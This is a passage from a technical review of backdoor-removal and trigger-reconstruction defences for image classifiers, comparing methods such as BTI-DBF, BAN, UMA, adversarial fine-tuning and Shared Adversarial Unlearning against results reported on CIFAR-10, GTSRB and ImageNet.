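The first two terms train the model to label clean and altered images correctly, as in Neural Cleanse. The third pulls the features of each clean image and its altered version together. It keeps acting as long as the features differ, even after the effect of the cross-entropy has weakened. Xu and colleagues did not try the repair without the third term, so its contribution is unknown.

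Xu and colleagues repeat the procedure five times. In each round, they reset the mask to zero, find the benign features of the partly repaired model, train the generator against that model and then fine-tune the model again. The paper gives 20 iterations of fine-tuning per round, but the commands for their released code set 30.

### How well it removes backdoors

Xu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The defender had 5% of the training data, or about 25 images per class for the ImageNet subset. They used six attacks on CIFAR-10 and five on each of the other datasets. BTI-DBF brought the attack success rate below 10% in all 16 cases and reduced clean accuracy by less than 5 points.

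They compared it with four other repair methods. NAD uses a purified copy of the model to guide fine-tuning, I-BAU retrains the model against adversarial perturbations, AWM masks weights that are sensitive to the trigger, and FeatureRE flips features. The differences were largest on the ImageNet subset, where the ASR after repair, in per cent, was:

| Attack | NAD | I-BAU | AWM | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF |
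|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.50 | 98.91 | 48.02 | 48.82 | 7.62 |
| Blended | 72.47 | 98.41 | 99.82 | 99.99 | 5.42 |
| WaNet | 8.54 | 95.94 | 13.90 | 5.39 | 3.38 |
| Input-Aware | 35.58 | 15.22 | 47.36 | 27.48 | 5.52 |
| BppAttack | 25.61 | 96.09 | 11.30 | 99.65 | 8.58 |

I-BAU did about as well as BTI-DBF on the two datasets with small images. It left an ASR of at most 0.05% on GTSRB and below 10% for every attack on CIFAR-10, and it lost about as much clean accuracy as BTI-DBF. Xu and colleagues used I-BAU's default settings throughout, which may not suit larger images. The comparison also lacks a control that fine-tunes on clean images alone.

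BTI-DBF also worked on three other networks, including a vision transformer, with an attack success rate of at most 5.65% after repair. On the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the rate was below 5% for both attacks tested, BadNets and WaNet.

Searching without a target label should help with all-to-all attacks, which have no single target. For five such attacks on CIFAR-10 models, the attack success rate fell from 65–92% to below 3%.

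### What the mask and the repeated rounds contribute

Xu and colleagues also ran the repair without the benign mask. Setting every mask value to 0 removes the first term of the generator's loss, so the generator simply changes the features as much as it can within the pixel bound. In a separate test, they kept the mask but did only one round. The ASR after repair on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Full method | No benign mask | One round only |
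|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.36 | 35.08 | 21.54 |
| Blended | 7.92 | 18.58 | 31.79 |
| WaNet | 0.94 | 28.39 | 10.51 |
| Input-Aware | 1.22 | 33.87 | 6.84 |
| BppAttack | 5.02 | 84.44 | 42.31 |

Without the mask that protects benign features, the generator's images led to the correct target label in at most 68% of trials, compared with at least 98% with it. Protecting these features evidently steers the generator towards the backdoor and away from other changes that would also confuse the model. The full method usually had lower clean accuracy than the shortened versions, by at most 1.7 points.

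The repeated rounds also matter, but it is less clear why. A new search may find patterns that the first one missed. Neural Cleanse, for example, needed three rounds to disable nine triggers. But if the single round used the same settings, five rounds also include five times as much fine-tuning. A fairer control would be to fine-tune the model for just as long on images from the first generator, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

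The choice of layer also affects whether the search finds the target label. For Input-Aware, the search found it in every trial using the last convolutional layer, but in only 16% of trials using a layer two steps earlier.

### Attacks that blur the separation

An attacker who knows about BTI-DBF could try to make the benign and backdoor features harder to separate. Xu and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10.

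Adap-Blended adds the trigger to some training images but keeps their correct labels, which makes triggered and clean images less distinct in feature space. BTI-DBF reduced the attack's success rate from 81.46% to 1.85%.

Xu and colleagues designed the other attack, Adaptive BadNets, themselves. The attacker trains a BadNets model, computes its benign mask and fine-tunes the model until the features outside the mask can also classify clean images. This should defeat the first step of the method, which assumes that those features give wrong answers. The method still reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 0.78%. However, the attacker works against one fixed mask, while the defender computes a new one from the finished model. Recomputing the mask throughout training would be a harder test.

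They also tried three attacks at the reviewers' suggestion:

| Attack | ASR, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (a trigger made from ordinary features) | 97.10, 1.88 | 92.79, 90.63 |
| Natural triggers in face photographs | 99.96, 2.86 | 82.53, 73.92 |
| Chessboard pattern over the whole image | 100.00, 0.00 | 92.56, 90.51 |

The repair lowered clean accuracy on the face photographs by 8.6 points, much more than in the main experiments. A reviewer had suggested the chessboard trigger, expecting the separation to fail on triggers that cover the whole picture. In *Author Response*, Xu and colleagues reply that they separate features, not pixels, so how much of the picture a trigger covers shouldn't matter. The result supports them, although *Checkerboard* (2026) later reported that BTI-DBF could not reconstruct another dense pattern of this kind.

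### BAN: what if the backdoor features don't stand out?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group, argue in *BAN* that the mask formula can reach a low value without separating any features. If every mask value is 1, the model classifies the images as well as before, so the first loss is low. No features remain for the second term, so the second loss is high, as the formula requires. In one CIFAR-10 model, the mask values added up to 8,189 out of 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.30, which is about the cross-entropy (ln 10) of a model that gives ten labels equal probabilities.

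A mask that separates the features can score better than this one only if the remaining features favour a wrong label strongly enough. In the two-feature example, the "speed limit" feature was active on a clean stop sign, so leaving it out of the mask improved the score. If that feature had been zero, the masks (1, 0) and (1, 1) would have scored the same.

The next table shows, for one model per attack, how much of the mask's possible total was left for the remaining features and the loss on those features. The last two columns show the share of 20 backdoored models that BTI-DBF detected, first in its original form and then with the remedy from *BAN*.

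| Attack | Left for remaining features, out of 8,192 | Loss on remaining features | Detected, original | Detected, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 138 | 2.17 | 25% | 90% |
| Blended | 74 | 2.22 | 0% | 100% |
| WaNet | 489 | 2.39 | 35% | 90% |
| Input-Aware | 297 | 2.25 | 95% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 932 | 2.78 | 100% | 100% |

The explanation fits BadNets and Blended, where the mask was almost full and detection was poor, and BppAttack, where the mask was less full and detection was better. It fits WaNet and Input-Aware less well, because BTI-DBF detected far fewer WaNet models even though the WaNet mask was less full. Still, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports a similar pattern: attacks that produce less prominent backdoor features are harder to defend against.

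The remedy is to add a penalty, λ‖m‖₁, to the mask formula. With λ at 0.75, the mask of the BadNets model shrank from 8,054 to 2,259. But the features outside the mask classified clean images almost as well (a loss of 0.26) as those inside it (0.21), so the penalty did not isolate the backdoor features. It may help because the generator's loss rewards changes only outside the mask, and an almost full mask leaves very little there to change.

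The useful range for the penalty's weight, λ, is narrow. In one example, the mask's total was 7,898 with λ at 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9, and at 0.9 the selected features could no longer classify the images. A defender can choose λ by watching this total, without knowing whether there is a backdoor.

These detection rates are far below those in the original BTI-DBF paper. Part of the gap may come from the measures used, since picking the most common label is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The triggers also differed, and the share of poisoned training data may have differed too. Xu, Liu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data. When they raised this to 10% for BadNets, the loss on the remaining features rose from 0.35 to 2.06, so the backdoor became much easier to separate.

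### BAN's repair without a trigger

BAN activates the backdoor by changing the model instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ to maximize the loss on clean images, with a limit of 0.3 on CIFAR-10. This noise makes a backdoored model give many clean images the target label. A clean model makes fewer mistakes under the same noise, and those mistakes don't favour one label.

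To detect a backdoor, the defender adds the noise, keeps only the features outside the penalised mask and checks whether one label dominates. To remove it, she minimises

ℓ(y, f(x)) + 0.5·ℓ(y, f̃(x))

where f̃ is the model with the noise added. This repair doesn't use the mask or a reconstructed trigger. It resembles the trigger-free method of Zhu, Wei and colleagues, which also shifts the weights to increase the loss.

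Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and, unlike the BTI-DBF paper, included fine-tuning on clean images alone. The ASR, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Before repair | Clean images only | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41 | 87.81 | 13.12 | 1.97 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 4.10 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 1.10 | 4.89 | 0.91 |
| Input-Aware | 97.88 | 0.46 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
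| BppAttack | 99.93 | 4.46 | 2.73 | 2.58 |

Using clean images alone was enough to remove WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack, so reconstructing the trigger made little difference for those attacks. It helped greatly with BadNets but not at all with Blended. BAN removed both BadNets and Blended, and its average clean accuracy was 92.43%, compared with 90.71% for BTI-DBF.

The Blended result contradicts the original paper, in which BTI-DBF left an ASR of 7.92%. The trigger in *BAN* was stronger, with noise making up 20% of the image instead of 10%. Other evidence suggests that BTI-DBF has trouble with this attack. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that BTI-DBF reconstructed a BadNets trigger well, but its Blended trigger looked very different from the true one. Three of them had also worked on BTI-DBF.

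On Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, BTI-DBF reduced the ASR of WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack to about 3% or less but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 20 points. BAN lowered it by 3 to 9 points, and clean fine-tuning again removed all the backdoors. The methods differed most on a Swin transformer, where BTI-DBF left the ASR of BadNets and Blended at almost 100%, while BAN reduced it to 2.91% and 26.20%, respectively.

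BAN was also faster at detection. It took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 seconds for BTI-DBF, and 19 minutes on the 200-class subset, compared with 97 minutes. BTI-DBF is therefore not fast on large images, even though it avoids a scan over classes.

For unlearning, the most useful missing experiment is running BTI-DBF's own repair with the penalised mask. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the penalty to improve BTI-DBF's detection but tested removal with the original version. We therefore don't know whether a better mask would have fixed the Blended result.

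### UMA: erasing the benign features instead

*UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) removes the target class's own features from a copy of the model before searching for a trigger, so that the search does not return natural features such as the dog's nose.

For a candidate label k, they first calculate lₖ, the average score that the model gives label k on images of other classes. They then fine-tune the copy to minimise

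Σ over class k of |s′ₖ(x) − lₖ| + Σ over other classes of [ ℓ(y, f′(x)) + β‖s′(x) − s(x)‖ ]

where s contains the original model's scores for all labels, s′ the copy's scores, and f′ is the copy. The first sum makes the copy treat images of class k as if they belonged to some other class. The second keeps its behaviour on the other classes nearly the same, with the aim of leaving any backdoor intact. They also freeze the first 40% to 50% of the layers for this reason.

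Next, the method searches the copy for a mask and pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does. A planted trigger should still work well on the copy, but a patch that imitates class k should no longer do so. The method also trains a rough model from scratch on the clean data and discards any patch that works on that model too, because a planted trigger should work only on a model that contains the backdoor.

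In their experiments on CIFAR-10 models with five kinds of backdoor, the search alone classified 65.2% of models correctly as clean or backdoored. Erasing the class's benign features before the search raised this to 84.2%, and the extra check raised it to 89.4%. The gain from erasing was largest for triggers hidden in an image's frequencies, where accuracy rose from 57% to 90%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 87% for colour filters, which the search alone already handled well.

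UMA also had a higher average AUC than Neural Cleanse (0.91 versus 0.72) on 1,000 competition models, half of which had backdoors designed to be hard to detect.

Unlike BTI-DBF, UMA needs a separate copy of the model and a separate search for every label. It was still faster than Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model, taking 195 seconds compared with 800. Zhao and colleagues did not use the patches to repair any models. To do so, a defender would first have to check that a patch found on the altered copy also activates the backdoor in the original model.

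## Can adversarial examples stand in for the trigger?

Most of the methods described so far search for something that works on many images, such as a patch, a generator or a shift in the features. A defender could instead make an adversarial example from each of her clean images and fine-tune the model on these examples with their correct labels. She would not need a mask, a generator or a target label. But this removes the backdoor only if the fine-tuning changes the weights that the trigger relies on.

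### How to compute an adversarial example

The defender starts from a clean image x with correct label y and looks for a change r that maximises

ℓ(y, f(x + r))

while changing no colour value by more than a limit ε. Papers call this an untargeted attack, because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, she picks a label t and minimises ℓ(t, f(x + r)) under the same limit.

The usual method for making adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the program computes the slope of the loss for every colour value, moves each value by a fixed amount in the direction that helps the attack, and reduces any total change larger than ε to ε. If ε is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255, each value moves by two of the 255 colour levels at a time and ends within eight levels of where it started.

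Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a model chooses between two labels by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32 image by a weight and adding the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, moving every value by 8/255 in the worst direction shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8, which is enough to overturn an answer the model was 99% sure of.

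A reconstructed patch has to work on many images, whereas an adversarial example can exploit a quirk of a single image. PGD may change every pixel, but only slightly, while the white square changes 16 pixels by up to the full range. An adversarial example limited to 8/255 per pixel therefore can't contain the white square, and can only activate the backdoor's features with a different pattern. It may not activate them at all, since clean models have adversarial examples too.

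Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, state that for an adversarial example to be a good substitute for the trigger, the backdoored model should give it the target label and a clean model should still give it the correct one. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who developed the trigger-free repair.) If a clean model also got it wrong, the change to the image would be exploiting some ordinary weakness or altering what the image shows. Zhu, Hu and colleagues derive this condition for a simplified network whose output changes linearly with its weights. A defender has no clean model, so she can't directly check how one would label the example.

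### Adversarial fine-tuning

In *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, Mu, Wang and Niu (2022) argue that untargeted adversarial examples often meet the first half of this condition by themselves. A later version of the paper calls the approach Progressive Backdoor Erasing.

A CIFAR-10 model with a WaNet backdoor gave the target label to about 40% of 10,000 untargeted adversarial examples. A clean model gave each of the ten labels to about 10%. In further tests with every CIFAR-10 class as the target, with GTSRB, and with BadNets, Blended, SIG and Input-Aware backdoors, the most common label was reportedly always the target.

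Mu and colleagues also found that, inside the backdoored network, the features of adversarial examples were close to those of triggered images, while adversarial examples made for a clean model had quite different features. The researchers speculate that the attack tends to activate the backdoor's neurons because this is an easy way to cause a mistake.

The feature comparison is weaker evidence than the label counts. Images that receive the same label must have somewhat similar features near the end of the network, whatever caused the label, and most of the clean model's examples received other labels. A fairer comparison would use a targeted attack to push examples towards the same label in a clean model.

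The repair has three stages:

1. The defender makes one untargeted adversarial example from each clean image, using the original backdoored model.
2. She fine-tunes the model on these examples with their correct labels.
3. She can then fine-tune it on the unaltered clean images to recover accuracy.

If an adversarial example activates the backdoor, the second stage has the same effect as training on stamped images, because the backdoor's features appear with every label instead of only the target label.

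Mu and colleagues used 5% of the training data as the clean set and compared the repair with fine-tuning on clean images alone. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, clean images only | ASR, adversarial fine-tuning | Clean accuracy: before, clean images only, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 14.17 | 2.37 | 85.55, 81.13, 81.79 |
| Blended | 99.04 | 26.54 | 3.88 | 85.07, 81.03, 81.68 |
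| SIG | 98.78 | 10.21 | 2.67 | 84.02, 80.98, 82.34 |
| Input-Aware | 99.24 | 8.77 | 1.62 | 94.65, 94.00, 93.25 |
| WaNet | 99.50 | 12.80 | 1.46 | 94.15, 93.42, 94.06 |

On GTSRB, the average ASR was 1.2%, compared with 11.8% for clean images alone. The third stage mainly restored accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised average clean accuracy from 83.9% to 86.7%, while the average ASR rose from 2.1% to 2.4%.

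Adversarial examples clearly helped in these models, but perhaps not for the reason given. They produce a large loss by design. If clean fine-tuning fails because its loss is too small, as the earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues argues, any difficult images might help. Training only on the adversarial examples that received a label other than the target would test this, but Mu and colleagues do not report that experiment.

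They also chose the settings of the adversarial attack separately for each kind of backdoor. A real defender doesn't know which kind she faces, so her results could be worse.

### Repair with poisoned training data

Sometimes a defender has the training data but can't tell which images are poisoned. For this case, Mu and colleagues made adversarial examples from the poisoned training data instead of a clean set, and left out the third stage. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, the ASR fell from 97.97% to 4.92% for BadNets, from 87.53% to 2.52% for Blended and from 95.02% to 4.97% for SIG. Clean accuracy fell by three to five points. On GTSRB the average ASR after repair was 3.7%, but the SIG model's clean accuracy dropped from 97.37% to 87.39%.

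With 10% of the images poisoned, the repair left ASRs of 14% to 29% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was only about 70%. As training continued, the ASR fell quickly and then slowly rose again. This is expected because the poisoned images still carry the trigger and the target label, so each pass through them reinforces the backdoor, while the other images weaken it.

Mu and colleagues suggest stopping early, while the ASR is low. That works in an experiment, where they can measure the ASR, but a defender without the trigger can't tell when it is lowest.

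Random cropping and flipping helped against BadNets at 1% poisoning. They move the patch away from its usual place, which weakens the link between the patch and the target label. With this step, the attack success rate after repair was 4.92%, compared with 12.08% without it, and clean accuracy was about six points higher.

### Why choose examples that fool two models?

In adversarial fine-tuning, the defender makes the adversarial examples once, while in ordinary adversarial training the defender makes new ones at every step, using the current weights. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* why ordinary adversarial training should remove a backdoor and why it is wasteful.

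If the trigger never changes an image by more than the limit ε, then any triggered image that fools the model is itself an adversarial example. The share of images that have an adversarial example within ε is therefore at least as large as the ASR, and pushing that share towards zero also pushes down the ASR. But the share is usually much larger than the ASR, because most adversarial examples have nothing to do with the backdoor, and training the model to resist all of them lowers clean accuracy.

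Wei and colleagues narrow the choice by keeping a frozen copy of the original backdoored model, f₀, beside the model being repaired, f. For example, f₀ classifies a stop sign with the white square as a speed limit sign. If the backdoor has survived in f, f makes the same mistake. So a triggered image that worked on f₀ and still works on f must fool both models into the same wrong label. They call an image that does this a shared adversarial example. If an image fools only f, or fools the two models into different labels, training on it does not address the surviving backdoor.

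The reverse does not follow, because two models can also share a mistake unrelated to the trigger. When the repair begins, f and f₀ are identical, so they share every adversarial example. The distinction between shared and unshared examples matters only once their weights differ.

### The objective of Shared Adversarial Unlearning

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) alternates between making examples and changing the weights. For each clean image, the program looks for an altered image x̃ that maximises

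λ₃ · ½[ ℓ(y, f(x̃)) + ℓ(y, f₀(x̃)) ] − λ₄ · JS(p, p₀)

p and p₀ are the probabilities that f and f₀ assign to the labels of x̃. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when p and p₀ are the same and grows as they differ. The first part pushes both models towards a mistake, and the second keeps their answers alike. Wei and colleagues set λ₃ to 0.01 and λ₄ to 1, and ran PGD for five steps with a limit of 0.2. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows a change of up to 51 levels out of 255.

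They then update the weights of f to lower

ℓ(y, f(x)) − log(1 − pₖ(x̃))

where k is the wrong label that f₀ gives x̃. If f₀ gives the correct label, the second term drops out.

This second term lowers the probability of the old wrong label but does not specify the correct one. In the earlier example, the model labels a stamped stop sign "speed limit" with 98% probability and "stop sign" with 1%. The slope for the speed-limit score is +0.98, the same as with cross-entropy. The slope for the stop-sign score is about −0.49 instead of −0.99, because all the labels other than "speed limit" share the upward push in proportion to their current probabilities. Some triggered images could therefore move from the target to another wrong label.

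### How SAU compares with Neural Cleanse

Wei and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and gave every defence 5% of it as clean images. The LF attack, which is new here, uses a smooth pattern made of low frequencies. The results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and attack | ASR before | Neural Cleanse: ASR, robust accuracy | SAU: ASR, robust accuracy | Clean accuracy before and after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
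| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 95.03 | 1.27, 89.16 | 1.53, 88.81 | 91.32, 89.31 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 99.92 | 99.92, 0.08 | 6.14, 64.89 | 93.47, 90.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 98.26 | 0.76, 90.87 | 1.27, 88.54 | 90.67, 91.59 |
| CIFAR-10, LF | 99.28 | 1.41, 87.48 | 4.18, 81.54 | 93.19, 90.32 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 98.27 | 98.27, 1.72 | 1.67, 57.96 | 84.48, 88.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 100.00 | 0.10, 50.82 | 0.53, 51.15 | 56.23, 51.52 |
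| Tiny ImageNet, Blended | 99.71 | 93.21, 3.96 | 0.06, 25.27 | 56.03, 50.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Input-Aware | 98.85 | 0.09, 52.19 | 0.33, 42.29 | 57.45, 54.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LF | 98.57 | 85.56, 8.07 | 0.97, 35.87 | 55.97, 52.65 |

Neural Cleanse left the Blended and SIG models on CIFAR-10 unchanged, presumably because it didn't detect their backdoors. On the three other CIFAR-10 models, its stamped images lowered the ASR slightly more than SAU did, even for Input-Aware, whose trigger changes from image to image. For these attacks, the main advantage of adversarial examples is that the repair doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor.

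A low ASR does not mean that robust accuracy is high. After SAU, the Blended model on Tiny ImageNet gave the target label to almost no triggered images, but it classified only 25% of them correctly, about half its accuracy on clean images. This may be partly because the unlearning loss penalizes only the old label. The blended pattern also obscures the picture, so even a model without a backdoor would probably lose some accuracy.

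Wei and colleagues also compared SAU with I-BAU, which looks for one perturbation that fools the model on many images and so comes closer to reconstructing a trigger. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU left the Input-Aware attack with an ASR of 63.36%, compared with 1.27% for SAU. This fits their argument that one shared perturbation can't represent a trigger that varies between images. But on Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU left BadNets with an ASR of 98.31%, even though the BadNets trigger is fixed, so varying triggers can't be I-BAU's only problem.

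The amount of poisoning made little difference to SAU. Even when the attacker poisoned half of the CIFAR-10 training data, the ASR after repair was below 5% for BadNets, Blended and LF. The highest ASR at any poisoning ratio was 11.58%, for Blended at 30%.

### Which part of SAU does the work?

To separate the two halves of SAU, Wei and colleagues swapped each for its counterpart in ordinary adversarial training. They trained every version for 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet and averaged five runs. Each cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, in per cent:

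| Examples | Loss on the examples | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU's | 0.27, 50.60 | 0.02, 51.47 | 0.72, 51.31 |
| Shared | Correct label | 0.30, 37.21 | 1.77, 38.35 | 0.17, 36.68 |
| Ordinary | SAU's | 28.57, 53.05 | 69.22, 53.16 | 68.65, 52.57 |
| Ordinary | Correct label | 2.48, 46.66 | 38.03, 46.39 | 13.68, 46.69 |

Shared adversarial examples removed the backdoor with either loss, and ordinary ones did worse with both, so difficult images alone are not enough. SAU's loss kept clean accuracy 13 to 15 points higher than training the shared examples towards their correct labels did.

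The third row is probably so poor because an ordinary attack targets only the current model. If f₀ still classifies the example correctly, SAU's loss on it is zero, so training on it does not change the model.

We cannot tell from the experiment whether the shared examples activated the backdoor, because Wei and colleagues did not report how many of them received the target label or how close their features came to those of triggered images.

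The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. A short round of fine-tuning with a few poisoned images revived the backdoor in most of the SAU-repaired models they tested. Their own method uses the model under repair as an estimate of the missing clean model. It looks for examples that the original model assigns to the target label but the model under repair still classifies correctly. SAU instead looks for examples that both models misclassify.

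### Triggers larger than the limit

SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the trigger. The warp's largest change to any colour value averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, and they limited PGD to changes of at most 0.2. On Tiny ImageNet the warp is therefore outside the range of changes that PGD can make, so the guarantee about the ASR no longer applies.

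Size can't be the whole explanation, however. A white BadNets patch changes a dark pixel by nearly 1, which is far beyond the limit and also outside the guarantee, yet SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. Small changes spread over the image must have affected the same weights as the patch, but for some reason this did not happen with the warp. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of the same kind of WaNet model to 0.23%, so stamped images can work when adversarial examples don't.

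### Do untargeted attacks really find the backdoor?

Abad and colleagues found almost the opposite of what Mu and colleagues had reported. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, they ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and the target label was among the least common results. For WaNet, where the two groups' results are easiest to compare, the differences were:

| | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
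|---|---|---|
| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Clean accuracy | 94.15% | 78.90% |
| ASR of the true trigger | 99.50% | 60.29% |
| Limit on each colour value | Chosen separately for each backdoor | 8/255 |
| Adversarial examples given the target label | About 40% | 1.03% |

The perturbation limit may account for much of the gap. Untargeted PGD increases the loss starting from the clean image, so with a small limit it will usually end in the nearest wrong class. With a larger limit it can increase the loss further and may reach the backdoor, where the model assigns very high probability to a wrong class.

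The WaNet backdoor of Abad and colleagues was also much weaker. A weak backdoor isn't a sufficient explanation, though, because their BadNets backdoor worked 97.30% of the time and untargeted examples did not favour its target label either. They also fine-tuned pretrained models for at most 20 epochs, which may have left the backdoor further from ordinary images than full training on poisoned data would.

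Their choice of target could also matter. They always used class 0, which is aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, and did not report how often the same attack turns images into aeroplanes in a clean model. If that is also rare in a clean model, 1.03% might be normal. Mu and colleagues did compare against a clean model, and they varied the target.

Both results can be correct, because the groups tested different models with different attacks, but at most one can hold in general. Mu and colleagues claim that the pattern holds whatever the attack or target. Running untargeted PGD on one model with a gradually increasing limit would show whether the limit explains the difference. Until someone does this, a defender can't assume that untargeted examples activate the backdoor, or that a flat distribution of labels means the model is clean.

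On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reached the target label on 98.18% of images for BadNets, 96.99% for Blended and 99.07% for WaNet, but only 22.34% for Input-Aware. At 32/255, the Input-Aware rate rose to 93.63%.

Abad and colleagues take the high success rates as evidence that many patterns can activate a backdoor, but they did not run the same attack on a clean model. Targeted attacks of this size usually succeed on ordinary classifiers too, so the rates alone are weak evidence about the backdoor. The differences between backdoor attacks are more informative. On Tiny ImageNet, with the same network and a limit of 8/255, targeted PGD succeeded on 91.50% of images for Blended but 34.49% for BadNets. Within that limit, PGD can imitate a faint pattern over the whole image but not a white patch, so the planted backdoor probably affected the result.

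### Unlearning with adversarially found triggers

Abad and colleagues also tried to repair models with adversarial examples. They used a targeted attack of their own, which relies on knowing the true trigger, so a real defender could not have made the same examples. They fine-tuned each model on the examples with their correct labels and then measured the attack's success again, with a limit of 8/255. The results, in per cent, were:

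| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.70 | 97.42 | 73.35 | 36.54 |
| WaNet | 99.28 | 97.67 | 83.47 | 53.18 |
| Blended | 95.73 | 98.03 | 74.01 | 89.84 |
| Input-Aware | 17.76 | 75.80 | 15.89 | 10.88 |

The paper describes these figures in two ways. One sentence treats them as a failure to remove the original trigger, such as the BadNets patch. The table's caption and another sentence define them as the success rate of the adversarial triggers used for unlearning.

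The numbers support the caption. For ResNet-18, ten of the twelve success rates are within three percentage points of those for ordinary targeted PGD before any repair. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, the rate for BadNets went from 34.49% to 36.54%, whereas the true patch had worked on 99.64% of images. The column therefore shows that the models remained about as easy to fool with targeted attacks as before, but not whether the true trigger still worked.

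The text also says that Input-Aware fell to near-random levels on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100. In the tables, Input-Aware's only high figure is on CIFAR-10, with VGG-19. The 17.76% for ResNet-18 is only a small fall, since targeted PGD had reached just 22.34% on that model.

Five epochs of training on the examples changed surprisingly little, possibly because the adversarial changes are specific to each image. A model can learn the correct labels of the altered images it trains on and remain vulnerable on new images, for which the attack computes new changes. A stamped patch is the same on every image, so what the model learns from one image applies more directly to the next.

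The low ASRs after adversarial fine-tuning and SAU are for the true trigger, so these results don't contradict them. A repaired model can no longer respond to the attacker's trigger and still be vulnerable to new adversarial examples, as most models without a backdoor are. Abad and colleagues also found such examples for models repaired by other methods. To tell a surviving backdoor from this ordinary vulnerability, they would need to report the true trigger's ASR alongside the attack's success, and run the same attack on a clean model.

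## How good must the reconstructed trigger be?

A defender can measure the size of her reconstructed trigger and count how many clean images the model gives the candidate label once she stamps the trigger on them. The search is designed to make that count high, so a high count is weak evidence that training on her trigger will remove the attacker's backdoor. She also can't compare her trigger with the attacker's, as researchers can when they planted the true trigger themselves.

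### Five measures of quality

| Measure | What it counts or compares | Why a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Own success rate | Stamped images that receive the candidate label | The search optimises it, even for a label without a backdoor |
| Visual likeness | The shape, colour and position of the two triggers | A model can learn to ignore patterns that nearly match the true one |
| Neuron overlap | The neurons that matter most to each trigger | It ignores how strongly each trigger activates them |
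| Feature distance | The features of images carrying each trigger | A pattern that hardly changes the features can score well |
| Target detection | The most common label of the altered images and the attacker's target | A pattern can reach the target label without using the backdoor |

A reconstructed trigger can have a high success rate even when the defender has the wrong target label. Suppose the attacker's target is "speed limit", but the defender searches for "yield" and finds a patch that makes the model label 99% of road signs "yield". This patch is unrelated to the backdoor, so training on it would probably leave the backdoor in place.

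In the six Neural Cleanse models, the success rate was above 97.5% for close and poor reconstructions alike. The neurons differed much more.

### Which neurons does the trigger activate?

Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of second-to-last-layer neurons that mattered most to each trigger, then measured how many neurons the two sets shared, as a fraction of all the neurons in either set. They chose 1% because the attack still worked when they set all the other neurons in the layer to zero.

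The last column of the table covers the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. It gives the rise in their average activation caused by the reconstructed trigger as a share of the rise caused by the true trigger.

| Model | Neuron overlap | Rise in activation, as share of true trigger's |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.892 | 87% |
| MNIST | 0.807 | 85% |
| PubFig | 0.775 | 68% |
| YouTube Face | 0.583 | 84% |
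| Trojan Watermark | 0.117 | 45% |
| Trojan Square | 0.104 | 40% |

Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.892 share about 94% of their neurons. At 0.104, they share about 19%. The reconstructed trigger for Trojan Square mainly used neurons other than the backdoor's, but it still raised the activation of the backdoor's neurons 40% as much as the true trigger did.

The YouTube Face overlap of 0.583 needs some caution because that layer has only 160 neurons. One percent of them is one or two neurons, so the figure must be an average of some kind. The small neuron count weakens the apparent link between overlap and the attack success rate (ASR) left after unlearning, because YouTube Face had both the lowest overlap and the highest remaining ASR of the four BadNets models.

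### Two repairs of Trojan Square

Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructed triggers for pruning, which sets the output of chosen neurons to zero. They ranked the neurons by how much the reconstructed trigger changed their activation and pruned the highest-ranked first. They stopped when the model no longer responded to the reconstructed trigger.

On road signs, pruning 30% of the layer's neurons brought the true trigger's success rate close to zero, and the reconstructed trigger's rate fell along a similar curve. Clean accuracy dropped by about five points.

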